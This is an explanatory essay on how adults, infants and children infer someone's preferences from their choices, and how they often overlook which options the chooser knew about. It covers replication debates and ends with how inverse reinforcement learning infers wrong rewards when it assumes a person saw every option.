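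In the first experiment, 415 people watched eight videos of someone choosing between two bowls. The person looked from one bowl to the other and reached into one after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Participants rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference). Each extra second of hesitation lowered the rating by 2.87 points, from about 36 after three seconds to 19 after nine. About one participant in ten ignored the time and gave the highest rating after every video.

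The second experiment, with 478 people, reproduced the friend's dilemma. The person in the videos chose A over B in three seconds and A over C in nine. Participants then predicted a choice between B and C. The two choices don't show which of these the person prefers, since both lost to A, but participants could infer from the times that C had come closer to being chosen. In further experiments, participants drew weaker conclusions when they knew the person was being careless. In the model, a careless person has a lower limit *θ*, so she decides quickly whatever she thinks of the options.

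An observer who reads Alice in this way will wrongly conclude that she much prefers the fast-food place to the bakery, because she walks there without pausing. She doesn't pause because it is the only place she has in mind. This example goes beyond the findings, since the person in the videos had both bowls in front of him and nobody had reason to think he had missed one. Hesitation is easier to interpret. If Alice stopped outside the unlocked building, looked at the door and then walked on, the observer would have good evidence that she had thought of going in.

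### When nobody mentions the menu

Most of these tasks asked participants directly about the actor's knowledge or put the important clue in plain view. Observers do much worse when nothing reminds them that a choice depends on the available options. *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* (Hu, Moon and VanEpps, 2026) showed this in six preregistered experiments with 10,092 adults in the United States.

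People usually like what they choose more when the menu is long, because it is more likely to include something they really like. Suppose a diner's liking for each side dish is a random number between 0 and 1. On average, the only dish on a menu scores 0.5, the best of two scores 0.67, and the best of six scores 0.86. In the first experiment, as Chicago Booth describes it, participants read about ordering a side dish at a restaurant that offered either two or six side dishes. Some chose for themselves and rated how much they liked their dish. Others saw what someone else had chosen and predicted how much that person would like it.

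In *Choice Context Matters* (Misbach, 2026), people who chose a dish for themselves liked it more when they had six to pick from than when they had two. Observers made far too little allowance for this, treating a choice from two dishes much like a choice from six.

Hu and colleagues conclude that people know the menu matters but usually fail to think of it. Observers came closer to the truth when they considered several menus at once, when they had to recall the number of options before making a prediction, or when the researchers described the other person as ranking the dishes rather than just choosing one. The students in Jern and colleagues' study may have done so well with sweets because their cards let them compare choices from large and small sets side by side.

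*People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects* also used a side-by-side comparison, and its results fit this explanation. In its two experiments, participants wanted to learn about a stranger who had chosen one object from each of two sets. They could see the sets but not the choices, and said which choice they would learn more from. They picked large sets over small ones, and sets whose objects differed in style over sets whose objects differed only in colour. They also thought a choice was more informative when every object in the set worked than when some were broken. So people can discount an option that was not open to the chooser, at least when they can see why and have another set to compare.

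If observers neglect the number of dishes on a menu, which they can count, they are unlikely to ask how many of those dishes the diner noticed. This is an inference, because Hu and colleagues varied the number of options on offer, not the number the chooser had in mind. If it is right, Alice's observer will treat her as having chosen between two coffees, when she was aware of only one.

The reminders made observers more accurate about menus, and participants in Rane and colleagues' maze experiment had also received a reminder, about notches, before they began. Without it, fewer than 70% might have recognised that the person in Alice's position preferred pink, although nobody has tested this.

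### Long lists and short lists

Observers draw conclusions from the length of a person's menu (what they could choose) and also from the length of their shortlist (what they would be happy to choose). Jang's dissertation chapter *Who Likes It More?* gives the example of Alex, who likes Godiva chocolate and two other brands, and Casey, who likes the same three and several more. Most people would guess that Alex likes Godiva more than Casey does.

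In one of Jang's eight studies, 152 people imagined buying drinks for two coworkers. One coworker wanted orange juice, or water if there was none. The other would take orange or grapefruit juice, or water if there was neither. The shop had one orange juice left and no grapefruit juice, and 71% of participants gave the orange juice to the coworker who had named only orange. In another study, 155 people read about two friends choosing a cuisine for dinner. One friend had narrowed the choice to two cuisines, and the other was still considering four. When asked which friend had the stronger liking for a cuisine on both lists, 73% chose the friend with the shorter list. People who worked in marketing or with customers made the same inference.

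When one person cuts her own list from four cuisines to two, she usually keeps the ones she likes best, so a place on the shorter list suggests stronger liking. Jang argues that people wrongly extend this rule to comparisons between two people. Casey may list more chocolates because Casey loves chocolate, including Godiva. Participants thought that a person with a longer list liked the whole category more, and they were less inclined to favour the shorter list after seeing lists from several categories.

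Jang then tested the inference with money at stake. One group of participants acted as buyers and listed the items they would purchase and what they would pay for each. Another group acted as sellers and could earn a bonus by setting a good price. The sellers charged more to buyers with short lists, but those buyers were not willing to pay more.

A person may also give a short list because they don't know what else is available. If someone asks Alice where she would go for coffee, she may name only the fast-food place, while a neighbour who knows the area names four places. An observer who reasons as Jang's participants did will conclude that Alice likes fast-food coffee more than the neighbour does, and the fewer places she knows, the stronger her preference will seem. This extrapolates from Jang's evidence, since the scenarios gave participants no reason to suspect that anyone was uninformed.

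### The observer already knows about the door

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much of it others know. If Alice's observer has this bias, his own knowledge of the door will make him likely to assume that she knows about it too. He will then attribute her walk to her taste alone.

*The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) reported such a bias in adults. In the study's story, a girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one had been. Vicki still believes that the violin is in the blue container. Participants gave the probability that she would look first in each of four containers.

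Participants who learned that Denise had put the violin in the red container gave an average probability of 34% that Vicki would look there, compared with 23% among participants who knew only that Denise had moved it somewhere else. They also gave a lower probability to the blue container, 59% against 71%. Participants who knew that the violin was in a purple container, in a place where Vicki had no reason to look, showed no significant bias. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge distorts their judgment if they can find a plausible reason for the other person to act in line with it. In this case, Vicki might look in the red container because it stood where the violin had originally been.

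Later studies found a much smaller effect. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of the experiment with 3,074 people in total. The effect of knowing the violin's location was 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study. This is a shift in people's answers of roughly 4 or 5 percentage points instead of 11. The effect of plausibility shrank even more, from 0.65 to 0.24. With about 50 people in each group, the original study had only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a further replication attempt, which failed.

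Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubt that the task measures self-centred thinking. In two of their experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container rated the red one higher than people who did not know where it was, although knowing the violin's location gave them no reason to favour red. But Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) cite many studies in which adults' own knowledge significantly biased their understanding of what others know and believe. The violin story therefore gives little support for a large curse of knowledge in adults, but it would be rash to conclude that they have none.

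Even a small bias can matter to Alice's observer, depending on how likely he already thought she was to notice notches. Suppose his own knowledge makes him 5 percentage points surer that she notices them, a figure borrowed from the violin task that nobody has measured for notches. In the three-maze example, if he would otherwise have given her a 50% chance of noticing, his probability that she prefers pink falls only from 0.83 to 0.82. If he would have given her a 90% chance, it falls from 0.54 to 0.40, and he changes his mind about which goal she prefers.

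### Forgetting what the other person can't see

In the violin story, participants have to work out what Vicki believes, but adults sometimes make mistakes even when they have been shown exactly what another person can't see. *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003) describes an experiment in which a participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of a grid of everyday objects. Some squares were covered on the director's side, so the director could not see what they held. The director gave instructions such as "move the tape". Both could see a cassette tape, but the participant also knew that a bag in one of the covered squares held a roll of sticky tape. The director could not have meant the roll, but participants tried to move the hidden object in 30% of such cases, and 71% of participants did so at least once. When the hidden object did not fit the instruction,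 nobody tried to move it.

Keysar and colleagues argue that adults have a sophisticated theory of mind but do not reliably use it to interpret what others do. Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, suggest more charitably that listeners make mistakes because they expect the speaker to allow for their point of view. A real speaker who knows that some squares are hidden from her will usually describe things more precisely to avoid confusion, but the director in the experiment was reading from a script. A listener who expects this precision will take "the tape" to mean the object that fits the word best, which for several of the instructions was the one hidden from the director.

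Hawkins and Goodman tested this online. With scripted instructions, participants tried to move the hidden object in 43% of cases. When directors used their own words, they were more precise, and the error rate fell to 24%. Twenty independent judges confirmed that the scripted instructions described the hidden object at least as well as the intended one. Without the two most confusing pairs of objects (two hairbrushes and two erasers), the error rate in the unscripted version fell to 10%.

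The wording of the script therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the original result. Rubio Fernandez (2017) also asks whether the task measures theory of mind or selective attention, since a participant could do well just by ignoring the covered squares. She notes that Keysar and his colleagues adapted their game from one that Krauss and Glucksberg published in 1977, in which adults made virtually no errors.

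If something similar happens with actions, telling an observer that Alice has never heard of the door may not be enough. When he sees her walk past it, he might still think she is not interested in what is behind it. The director task can only suggest this, because it tests what people take a speaker to mean, and no participant had to judge what the director liked.

### From a choice to a motive

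An observer who decides that Alice chose fast food over the bakery will probably want to know why. *I know why you voted for Trump* (Barasz, Kim and Evangelidis, 2019) reports seven studies in which observers assumed that the most extreme feature of the option someone chose had mattered most to her. For example, if a candidate has an extreme position on one issue, observers conclude that people voted for him because of that issue. Some of those voters may have disliked the position and voted for him for another reason.

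Barasz and colleagues call this the value-weight heuristic, because observers use a feature's value to infer how much weight the chooser gave it. When a feature is extreme, observers feel they know more about the chooser's preferences, sometimes mistakenly.

Suppose the coffee at the fast-food place is extremely sweet. Alice's observer may then mistake her ignorance of the door for a taste for sugar. He can carry this belief into unrelated situations, such as bringing her a coffee at work. The price and the queue lead to a similar mistake. Under the naïve utility calculus, a person who accepts a price or a wait must value the reward enough to make up for it. If the observer thinks that Alice could have had better coffee without waiting, he has to suppose that she likes the fast-food coffee very much. Both predictions about the observer are extrapolations, because the value-weight studies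 concern how people infer a motive from a chosen option, not whether the chooser knew of another option.

People seem to be more careful about drawing conclusions from a choice when it is their own. Luo (2024) presents studies in which people thought that their own stated preferences gave others too little information about them, but that the same kind of statement from someone else was very informative. Alice might protest that nobody can tell what she likes from where she buys her coffee, yet feel sure that she knows what her neighbour likes from where he buys his.

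## When do children start to take account of what others know is available?

Some experiments suggest that babies of six months already allow for what a person can see when they judge what she wants, even though adults often forget that a choice depends on the options the chooser had. Babies can't explain their judgments, so nearly all of this evidence comes from how long they look at a scene. Psychologists disagree about how much understanding those looking times reflect.

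### What looking times can show

Babies tend to look longer at events that go against their expectations. In the violation-of-expectation method, researchers show a baby scenes that could lead her to expect something, then compare how long she looks at an outcome that fits and one that doesn't. *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) describes two such tasks that started much of the research on how infants understand actions.

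In Gergely and Csibra's detour task, babies of 6 to 12 months watch a figure go round an obstacle to reach a target. The researchers then remove the obstacle. Babies look longer if the figure still makes the detour than if it takes the straight path, which suggests that they expected the figure to save effort. If the obstacle was never in the way, they look for about the same time in both cases, presumably because the earlier detour was already unnecessary.

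In Woodward's reaching task, babies watch a person repeatedly grasp one of two toys, such as a bear rather than a ball. The toys then swap places, and the person either grasps the bear in its new place or reaches to the old place and grasps the ball. Babies of 5 to 12 months look longer at the reach to the old place, which should be familiar to them if they noticed only the arm's movement. They seem to have taken the earlier reaches as aimed at the bear.

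Song, Baillargeon and Fisher (2014), in *The Development of Infants’ Use of Novel Verbal Information*, describe how such a test runs. Each baby sat on a parent's lap in front of a booth containing a toy egg and a toy tree, while the parent kept quiet with closed eyes. Two observers, who could not see the toys, watched the baby through peepholes and held down a button whenever she looked at the scene. The test trial ended when she looked away for two seconds or had looked for 40 seconds in total. One experiment included 46 babies aged about 12 months. The researchers excluded another 17, nine of them because they looked for the full 40 seconds.

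Babies may have to learn to expect that people reach for objects. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) found, in five experiments with 117 babies, that three-month-olds did not assume that someone who reaches is after an object rather than a place. They quickly learned which it was for a particular person after watching her reach. According to Baillargeon and colleagues, babies from about nine months also treat a preference as belonging to one person, so after watching one woman repeatedly choose the bear, they have no expectation about what a second woman will choose.

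### Taking the only toy

A variant of Woodward's task tests whether babies consider what else the person could have chosen. The person again grasps the bear every time, but there is no ball until the final test. Babies then look about equally long whichever toy she grasps. Baillargeon and colleagues argue that the babies have no basis for expecting her to choose either toy, since she may have taken the bear only because nothing else was there.

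Alice's observer needs to reason this way. The result also makes it harder to claim that babies merely associate the hand with the bear, since the hand touches the bear just as often whether or not there is a ball.

But babies do not always reason so strictly. In another version, the person repeatedly chooses the bear over the ball, then chooses between the bear and a new toy, such as a truck. Babies look longer when she takes the truck, so they seem to expect her to choose the bear again. Baillargeon and colleagues suggest that babies think she likes the bear and expect her to go on liking it when the options change. This is often a sensible guess, although her earlier choices showed only that she prefers the bear to the ball and gave no direct evidence about trucks.

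### Do babies need to know the preference at all?

Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, explain the one-toy result differently. They doubt that babies hold back a prediction because they lack evidence of a preference. If babies did, a baby who saw A chasing B would have no reason to expect the chase to continue once C appeared, because she wouldn't know whether A prefers B to C. Real situations change constantly, so a baby who needed evidence about every new object could make little use of what she had learned about other people's goals.

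Their alternative is that repeatedly approaching a lone object doesn't clearly show a goal. If so, a clearer sign of a goal should restore the expectation, even though babies still don't know how the person would rank a new object against the old one.

They tested this with 32 nine-month-olds, after excluding 19 others. The babies watched an animated red block approach a single object. For half of them, a wall stood in the way and the block went round it. The other half saw the block follow the same curved path with no wall. A new object then appeared, and the block approached either that or the old object, which now stood on the opposite side. In a second experiment, another group saw a shorter wall that did not justify such a wide detour.

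| What babies saw at first | Looking time when the block went to the new object | Looking time when it went to the old object |
|---|---|---|
| A detour round a wall in the way | 10.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| The same path with no wall | 5.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| The same path with a wall too short to require it | 7.6 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

As a group, only the babies who had seen the necessary detour looked longer when the block went to the new object. Twelve of those 16 looked longer, compared with seven of the 16 who had seen no wall. The two groups differed statistically significantly (*p* = 0.023).

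Baillargeon and colleagues accept the result but interpret the detour as evidence of a preference. Someone who goes to some trouble to reach a toy probably likes it, as the naïve utility calculus also implies. Hernik and Southgate can reply that the detour doesn't show whether she would like that toy better than the new one. That is correct, but babies also expect a person who chose the bear over the ball to choose the bear over a truck, so they may well make the same inference here.

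The experiment therefore shows that babies can expect someone to keep pursuing a goal even without evidence comparing it with the new option. It doesn't settle whether babies take this to mean that the person likes the goal. Nor does it show that they ignore the available options when they judge preferences, because predicting what someone will do next is different from working out what that person likes best.

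### A toy that only the baby can see

The one-toy test differs from Alice's situation because the second toy really is missing, whereas the bakery is there and only Alice fails to take it into account. Luo and Baillargeon (2007) came much closer to her situation in a study of babies aged twelve and a half months. A woman repeatedly reached for toy A while toy B was also on the stage, always visible to the baby. For some babies, the woman could see B too, through a transparent screen. For others, an opaque screen hid it from her. In a further version, the woman had put B behind the opaque screen herself.

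When the woman could see B, babies treated her reaches for A as a sign that she preferred it. They did the same when she had placed B behind the screen herself, because she knew it was there. When she had no way of knowing about B, they looked about equally long whether she later took A or B. They seem to have judged her choice by the options she knew about, even though they could see B themselves.

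Luo and Johnson (2009), in *Recognizing the role of perception in action at 6 months*, reported a similar result with babies half that age. Six-month-olds treated the woman's repeated reaching for one toy as a preference only when she could perceive both toys, and not when a large screen hid the other toy from her or she sat with her back to it.

Babies also seem to take into account how easily something comes to a person's mind. In an experiment that Baillargeon and colleagues describe, a woman watched someone put a transparent cover over one toy and an opaque cover over another, identical toy. The toys were equally easy to reach. Sixteen-month-olds expected her to reach for the one she could still see, even though a small screen kept them from seeing either toy themselves. They may have expected this because she had to remember the other toy.

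Someone may also want a toy but leave it where it is because something prevents them from picking it up. When a woman only gazed at toy A and never picked it up, eight-month-olds did not conclude that she preferred it. They did conclude this if she was holding a two-handled cup or sat behind a window too small to reach through.

Other experiments suggest that one-year-olds are less capable. Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007) doubt that babies this age learn what others know just by watching them look at things. In their study, an adult excitedly asked for a toy, and the sensible response was to give her the one she had not seen before. Fourteen-month-olds could pick it out if they had shared the other toys with her earlier, but not if they had only watched her look at them.

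*The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes other mixed results. In one study, all the toys were equally familiar to the babies, and twelve-month-olds handed over the one that was new to the adult. In another, one toy was new to the adult and a different one was new to the child. Thirteen-month-olds chose the toy new to themselves, while nineteen-month-olds chose the one new to the adult. The younger babies seemed able to use what the adult had seen only when it did not conflict with their own interest in a toy.

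Younger babies do better on tasks that measure where they look than on tasks that ask them to hand something over, perhaps because looking is easier for them. But not all researchers who measure looking consider the matter settled. Ikeda, Kanakogi and Hirai (2022) wrote in *Visual perspective-taking ability in 7- and 12-month-old infants* that it was still unknown whether babies under a year can work out what another person sees.

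### Remembering what someone else saw

The six-month-olds' behaviour may have a simpler explanation. In *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023) tested the idea that young babies remember something better when someone else is attending to it too. In their animations, a figure watched a ball go behind one screen. Curtains then closed in front of the figure, and only the baby saw the ball move behind another screen. One of the screens dropped to reveal nothing behind it.

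Eight-month-olds reacted as though the ball should still be where the figure had last seen it, even though the babies had seen it move afterwards. When nobody else was in the scene, they remembered its latest position. Twelve-month-olds did not show this bias. The full study included 351 babies across several versions.

A bias like this could produce Luo and Johnson's result without any reasoning about choice. A six-month-old may barely register a toy that the woman can't see, and so treat the scene much as if it had only one toy. The baby would then reach the right conclusion because she had missed the other toy herself. Manea and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their finding makes it a serious possibility.

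The simpler explanation works less well for Luo and Baillargeon's older babies, who were past the age at which the bias disappeared. But other people's views still affect babies after their first birthday. Kampis and Kovács (2022), in *Seeing the World From Others’ Perspective*, found that fourteen-month-olds searched a box for longer when another person believed an object was still in it. To rule out the simpler explanation, researchers could check whether babies remember toy B as well when it is hidden from the woman as when she can see it.

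### What does a baby have to understand?

On Gergely and Csibra's teleological account, babies explain an action by its goal and the physical situation, without attributing mental states to the person. For example, a figure goes round a wall because the target is on the other side and the wall is in the way. This account fits the detour task well and requires less of babies than the other two.

A baby who goes a step further keeps track of what a person has and hasn't seen, and leaves out options that person doesn't know about. This baby recognises ignorance but cannot represent a false belief. A baby with full belief attribution can also represent a person's false belief and predict what she will do as a result. The accounts make different predictions about what babies will conclude in the experiments with the screen, and in one where a toy moves from a green box to a yellow box while its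 owner is away.

| Scene | From the situation alone | From what she knows | From what she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes A and can see B | She prefers A | She prefers A | She prefers A |
| She takes A, and a screen hides B from her | She prefers A | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| She takes A, having put B behind the screen | She prefers A | She prefers A | She prefers A |
| Her toy moves from green to yellow while she is away | She will reach for yellow | No prediction, or a mistake | She will reach for green |

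Luo and Baillargeon's results count against an explanation from the physical situation alone, even one that includes the woman's line of sight. The opaque screen blocked her view of B whether or not she had put B there herself, yet babies drew different conclusions in the two cases, so they must have used what had happened earlier. Tracking what she knew is enough to explain all three results, without assuming that babies attributed false beliefs to her.

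The main evidence that infants take account of false beliefs comes from Onishi and Baillargeon's 2005 experiment with a green box and a yellow box. Scott (2010) describes how, when a woman should have believed a toy was in the green box but it was really in the yellow one, fifteen-month-olds looked longer if she reached for the yellow box than if she reached for the green one. When she should have believed it was in the yellow box, the pattern reversed.

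Scott and Baillargeon (2009) discuss a rival explanation, that babies simply expect ignorant people to make mistakes. The woman doesn't know where her toy is, so they expect her to look in the wrong box. With only two boxes, the wrong box is also the one where she believes the toy to be. An experiment with three boxes could distinguish the two explanations, because only one of the two wrong boxes would match her belief.

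The same rival reading can explain the result of *Attribution of Beliefs by 13-Month-Old Infants*. In its animations, an animal looked for an object after receiving or missing information about where it was. Thirteen-month-olds expected the search to succeed only if the animal had received the information. The paper presents this as support for belief attribution, but babies could also form this expectation by linking knowledge with success and ignorance with failure. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a wider debate about whether babies in such tasks use a weaker representation instead of belief.

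To infer what Alice wants, an observer often needs to track only what she knows. If he realises that she doesn't know about the door, he can leave the bakery out of her options and draw no conclusion about her taste. He doesn't need to know what she believes is in the courtyard. In the food-truck example, though, the observer could infer that the student likes Mexican food only by attributing to him a mistaken expectation about what was behind the building.

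### How well do the infant results replicate?

Researchers have had the most trouble with tests that record where children look in anticipation of an action. Baillargeon and colleagues cite one such experiment by Cannon and Woodward, in which eleven-month-olds looked ahead to the toy a hand had grasped before, even though the toys had swapped places. But Ganglmayer (2019) describes an earlier study in which babies of 9 and 12 months expected an animated fish to repeat its old path. Two-year-olds anticipated both the path and the goal, and only three-year-olds and adults reliably anticipated the goal. Similar studies with human actors have also given mixed results.

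An influential false-belief study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra used the same method. They reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where an actor falsely believed a ball was hidden, before she reached for it. In 2021, Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 160 children in two laboratories. Only about half of the children looked to the correct place even when they did not have to consider a false belief. The test had failed to get children to predict the action at all, so the replication does not show whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs.

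The ManyBabies collaboration, which runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories, designed a large study around a more basic distinction, between an actor who knows where her target is and one who does not. It tests whether the anticipatory looks of toddlers aged 18 to 27 months differ between the two cases. An observer of Alice has to make a similar distinction. However, the study measures anticipation in toddlers, so its results could not by themselves confirm or overturn the looking-time findings with babies of 6 and 12 months.

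Woodward's basic finding is better supported because, as Baillargeon and colleagues note, many laboratories have reproduced it. The one-toy result has also appeared in several studies, including Hernik and Southgate's group without a wall, although they explain it differently. Luo's findings about what the woman could see are less certain. They depend partly on babies looking about equally at two events, which could mean that the babies had no expectation, but also that they were bored or that the study was too small to detect an expectation. A direct comparison between conditions, like the one Hernik and Southgate report, is better evidence than a significant difference in one group and none in another.

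The failed replications do not affect the studies of older children, in which a child says or shows what someone else wants. Those studies have their own weaknesses, such as small groups and questions that suggest the answer.

### What a rare choice reveals

Before children can infer a preference from someone's options, they have to accept that other people may like different things. In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, a woman showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out her hand and asked the child for some food. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) report in *The Child as Econometrician* that 69% of the eighteen-month-olds' offers were broccoli, compared with 12.5% of the fourteen-month-olds'. The younger children mostly gave her the crackers they liked themselves.

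This seems to conflict with the finding that nine-month-olds treat a preference as personal. The nine-month-olds only had to avoid assuming that a second woman shared the first one's taste, whereas the fourteen-month-olds had to act on a taste opposite to their own. Lucas and colleagues suggest that a very young child can reasonably assume that everyone likes the same things. Her family's tastes are probably similar, and a few exceptions can look like chance. As she sees more choices, the exceptions become too regular to dismiss, and separate preferences for each person explain the choices better.

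By the age of three or four, children can use the mixture of available options to infer what someone likes. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) showed children a box of toys from which a squirrel puppet picked five red discs. The box held only red discs, an equal mix of red discs and blue flowers, or a mix with only 18% red discs. The child then chose a toy for Squirrel from a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder. Children matched Squirrel's choice in an average of 0.96 of the two rounds when the box held only that kind of toy, 1.29 when that kind made up half of the box, and 1.67 when it was rare.

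Lucas and colleagues explain this with the soft choice rule, treating every toy in the box as one of Squirrel's options. Suppose Squirrel either has no preference or likes red discs so much that he is 20 times as likely to take any particular disc as any particular flower. Suppose also that the mixture hardly changes as he takes toys out. If 18% of the toys are discs, he is about 1,900 times as likely to take five discs in a row if he likes them as he is if he has no preference. If half are discs, he is about 25 times as likely. If all are discs, he is equally likely to take five in a row either way, so his picks give no evidence about whether he likes them.

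The model's predictions closely matched the children's choices, except that children tended to pick the disc somewhat more often than it predicted when the box held only discs. That difference may have been chance, but Lucas and colleagues point out that Squirrel could also have taken nothing, and the model fit the choices better when they added one unseen alternative. Children may have counted taking nothing as one of his options. If so, they should no longer show this tendency when they learn that he had to take something.

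Squirrel looked into the box in every version, so children had good reason to think he knew what was there. If he had instead reached in through a hole and felt only discs near the top, his taking five discs would have been little evidence of what he liked, however many flowers lay underneath.

### Choosing without knowing what you like

A person can also know every option and still not know which one she would enjoy. In *Beliefs about desires*, Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues tested whether four- and five-year-olds understand this. An experimenter introduced two puppets and two unusual fruits, rambutans and African cucumbers. One puppet knew what both fruits tasted like, and the other had never seen them. Both puppets picked a rambutan. One said "Yum!" and the other said "Yuck!", and children had to say which was which.

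All 16 children thought that the knowledgeable puppet had said "Yum!" If they had assumed that a choice always shows what someone likes, they would have expected both puppets to enjoy the fruit and would have had to guess which one said it. But they might have paired knowledge with a pleasant taste simply because both are good, so in a further experiment the children heard only that one puppet had changed its mind after a bite. Fifteen of 16 said it was the puppet that had not known the fruits.

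Children found it harder to work backwards. When they heard which puppet liked its fruit and had to say which had never tasted it before, 12 of 16 correctly chose the one that said "Yuck!", and 12 of another 16 did so in a repeat. If all 32 children had been guessing, 24 or more would be right only about once in 290 attempts. When the clue was a change of mind instead, 13 of 16 were right, although the researchers had replaced four other children who failed a memory question.

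These children understood that an uninformed choice is a poor guide to someone's tastes. But the puppets knew that both fruits were available and not how they tasted, whereas Alice knows how good the bakery's coffee is but not that she can get in. The experimenter also drew attention to what the puppets knew, by describing it or asking which one had been ignorant. It is still unclear whether a five-year-old who sees Alice walk past the courtyard would think to ask if she knew about the door.

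Jara-Ettinger and colleagues chose four- and five-year-olds because children begin to reason explicitly about mistaken beliefs at about that age. A three-year-old often predicts that another person will act on something only the child knows. A child who did this would misread Alice's walk in the same way as an adult with the curse of knowledge.

### Keeping two explanations open

An observer who can't tell whether Alice dislikes the bakery or hasn't noticed the door needs to treat both explanations as possible. Leahy and Carey argued in 2020 that many children under four cannot do this. On their account, a young child imagines one possibility and treats it as fact.

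In a task by Redshaw and Suddendorf, an experimenter drops a ball into a tube that forks into two exits. The child has to catch the ball, and can be sure of doing so by holding a hand under each exit. Two-year-olds usually cover only one exit, while most four-year-olds cover both. A child might cover only one because she doesn't think of using both hands, so the task alone doesn't prove that she can't think of two outcomes.

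Leahy and Carey's account is compatible with the looking-time results. A baby who looks equally at two outcomes may have no expectation about either, which requires much less than thinking that either could happen. If the account is right, a three-year-old might accept that Alice doesn't know about the door when told so, but otherwise settle on a single explanation and so be unable to do joint inference.

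## What goes wrong when a machine assumes the person saw every option?

Young children may settle on one explanation of Alice's walk because they can't keep two in mind. Most machines that learn from behaviour have only one explanation available, because their designers assume the person knew every option.

### How a machine estimates a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of what someone did at each step and searches for a reward function that explains it. The machine judges each candidate *R* as an observer judges goals in inverse planning, by how probable it makes the steps the person took:

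*P*(path | *R*) = Π *π*(*a* | *s*; *R*, *T*)

To find *π*, the machine has to solve a planning problem, which requires knowing where each step leads. Rane and colleagues note that designers typically give the machine the true *T*. Even if *T* is correct about every building in town, it can misrepresent how Alice plans, because she uses *T̃*.

Another common method, maximum causal entropy, adjusts a single reward function until the predicted number of visits to each place matches the person's actual number. Suppose we treat each of the three mazes as a single choice between pink and yellow, *β* is 1, and both goals start with a reward of 0. Alice goes to pink once and to yellow twice. The machine predicts 1.5 visits to each, so it raises yellow's reward by 0.5 and lowers pink's by 0.5. It then predicts about 2.2 visits to yellow, which is slightly too many, so it makes a smaller correction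 in the other direction. The rewards settle with yellow's about 0.69 higher than pink's.

If the machine plans with *T̃* instead, it predicts that Alice will go to yellow in the two notched mazes whatever the rewards are. Only her walk in the open maze can therefore change its estimate of the rewards. She went to pink there, so the machine assigns pink a higher reward than yellow. Using the same method on the same walks, the machine infers opposite preferences depending on which map it plans with.

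### From an overlooked door to a false preference

A wrong reward function is not always a problem. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes machines that only have to imitate a person from machines that have to infer what she wants. A machine that imitates Alice will walk to the fast-food place as she does, whatever her reason.

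Estimating rewards is useful mainly because it lets the machine predict behaviour in new situations. In an example from Rane and colleagues, a machine that has seen someone avoid spinach at home can predict that she will avoid it in a restaurant. But a wrongly inferred preference carries over just as easily. Suppose a machine orders coffee for Alice's office, and both places deliver. The door no longer matters, but the machine still orders from the fast-food place. If it always picks the option with the higher estimated reward, even a small error that reverses the ranking gets her the wrong coffee every day.

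The error can affect other choices when the machine describes options by their features. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. It could then favor flashy packaging and high prices in everything else it buys for her.

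Such an error can sustain itself when people do not claim federal support because they have never heard of it. Suppose 1,000 households are eligible for a benefit, 400 have heard of it, and 360 of those apply. A machine that assumes all 1,000 knew will count 640 refusals. Under the soft choice rule with *β* = 1, it will conclude that applying is worth 0.58 less to a typical household than not applying. If it counted only the 400 who knew, it would conclude that applying is worth 2.2 more.

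If an agency used the first estimate to decide whom to write to, it would not write to these households. The next year, most of them would still not have heard of the benefit, and the machine would treat their not applying as further evidence that they did not want it. It might also predict that they have no interest in a heating subsidy. But some people know about a benefit and decide against it, so the agency can't assume that everyone who doesn't apply is uninformed.

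### How large can the error be?

Rane and colleagues support their argument with a formula from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. It limits how much worse a machine performs on the real task if it assumes the true map instead of estimating the person's construal:

performance gap ≤ *γ* · *R*max / (1 − *γ*)² · *d*

*R*max is the largest reward or penalty for a single step. *d* is the largest total, over every action in every place on the map, of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each possible result under *T* and *T̃*. For example, suppose Alice thinks an open passage is blocked. She believes a step forward has a probability of 0 of taking her inside and 1 of leaving her outside, but the true probabilities are 1 and 0. Each differs by 1, so *d* is 2, the largest value it can have.

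With *γ* = 0.9 and *R*max = 1, the bound is 0.9 / 0.01 × 2 = 180. The total reward over an endless series of steps must lie between −10 and 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Any two ways of acting can therefore differ by at most 20, so a bound of 180 doesn't exclude any possible difference.

The bound is useful here only when *d* is below about 0.22, meaning Alice is wrong about the result of any step by no more than 11 percentage points. An overlooked passage always gives *d* = 2, even if it is on the far side of town and she would never use it. The formula therefore gives the same bound for serious and trivial oversights.

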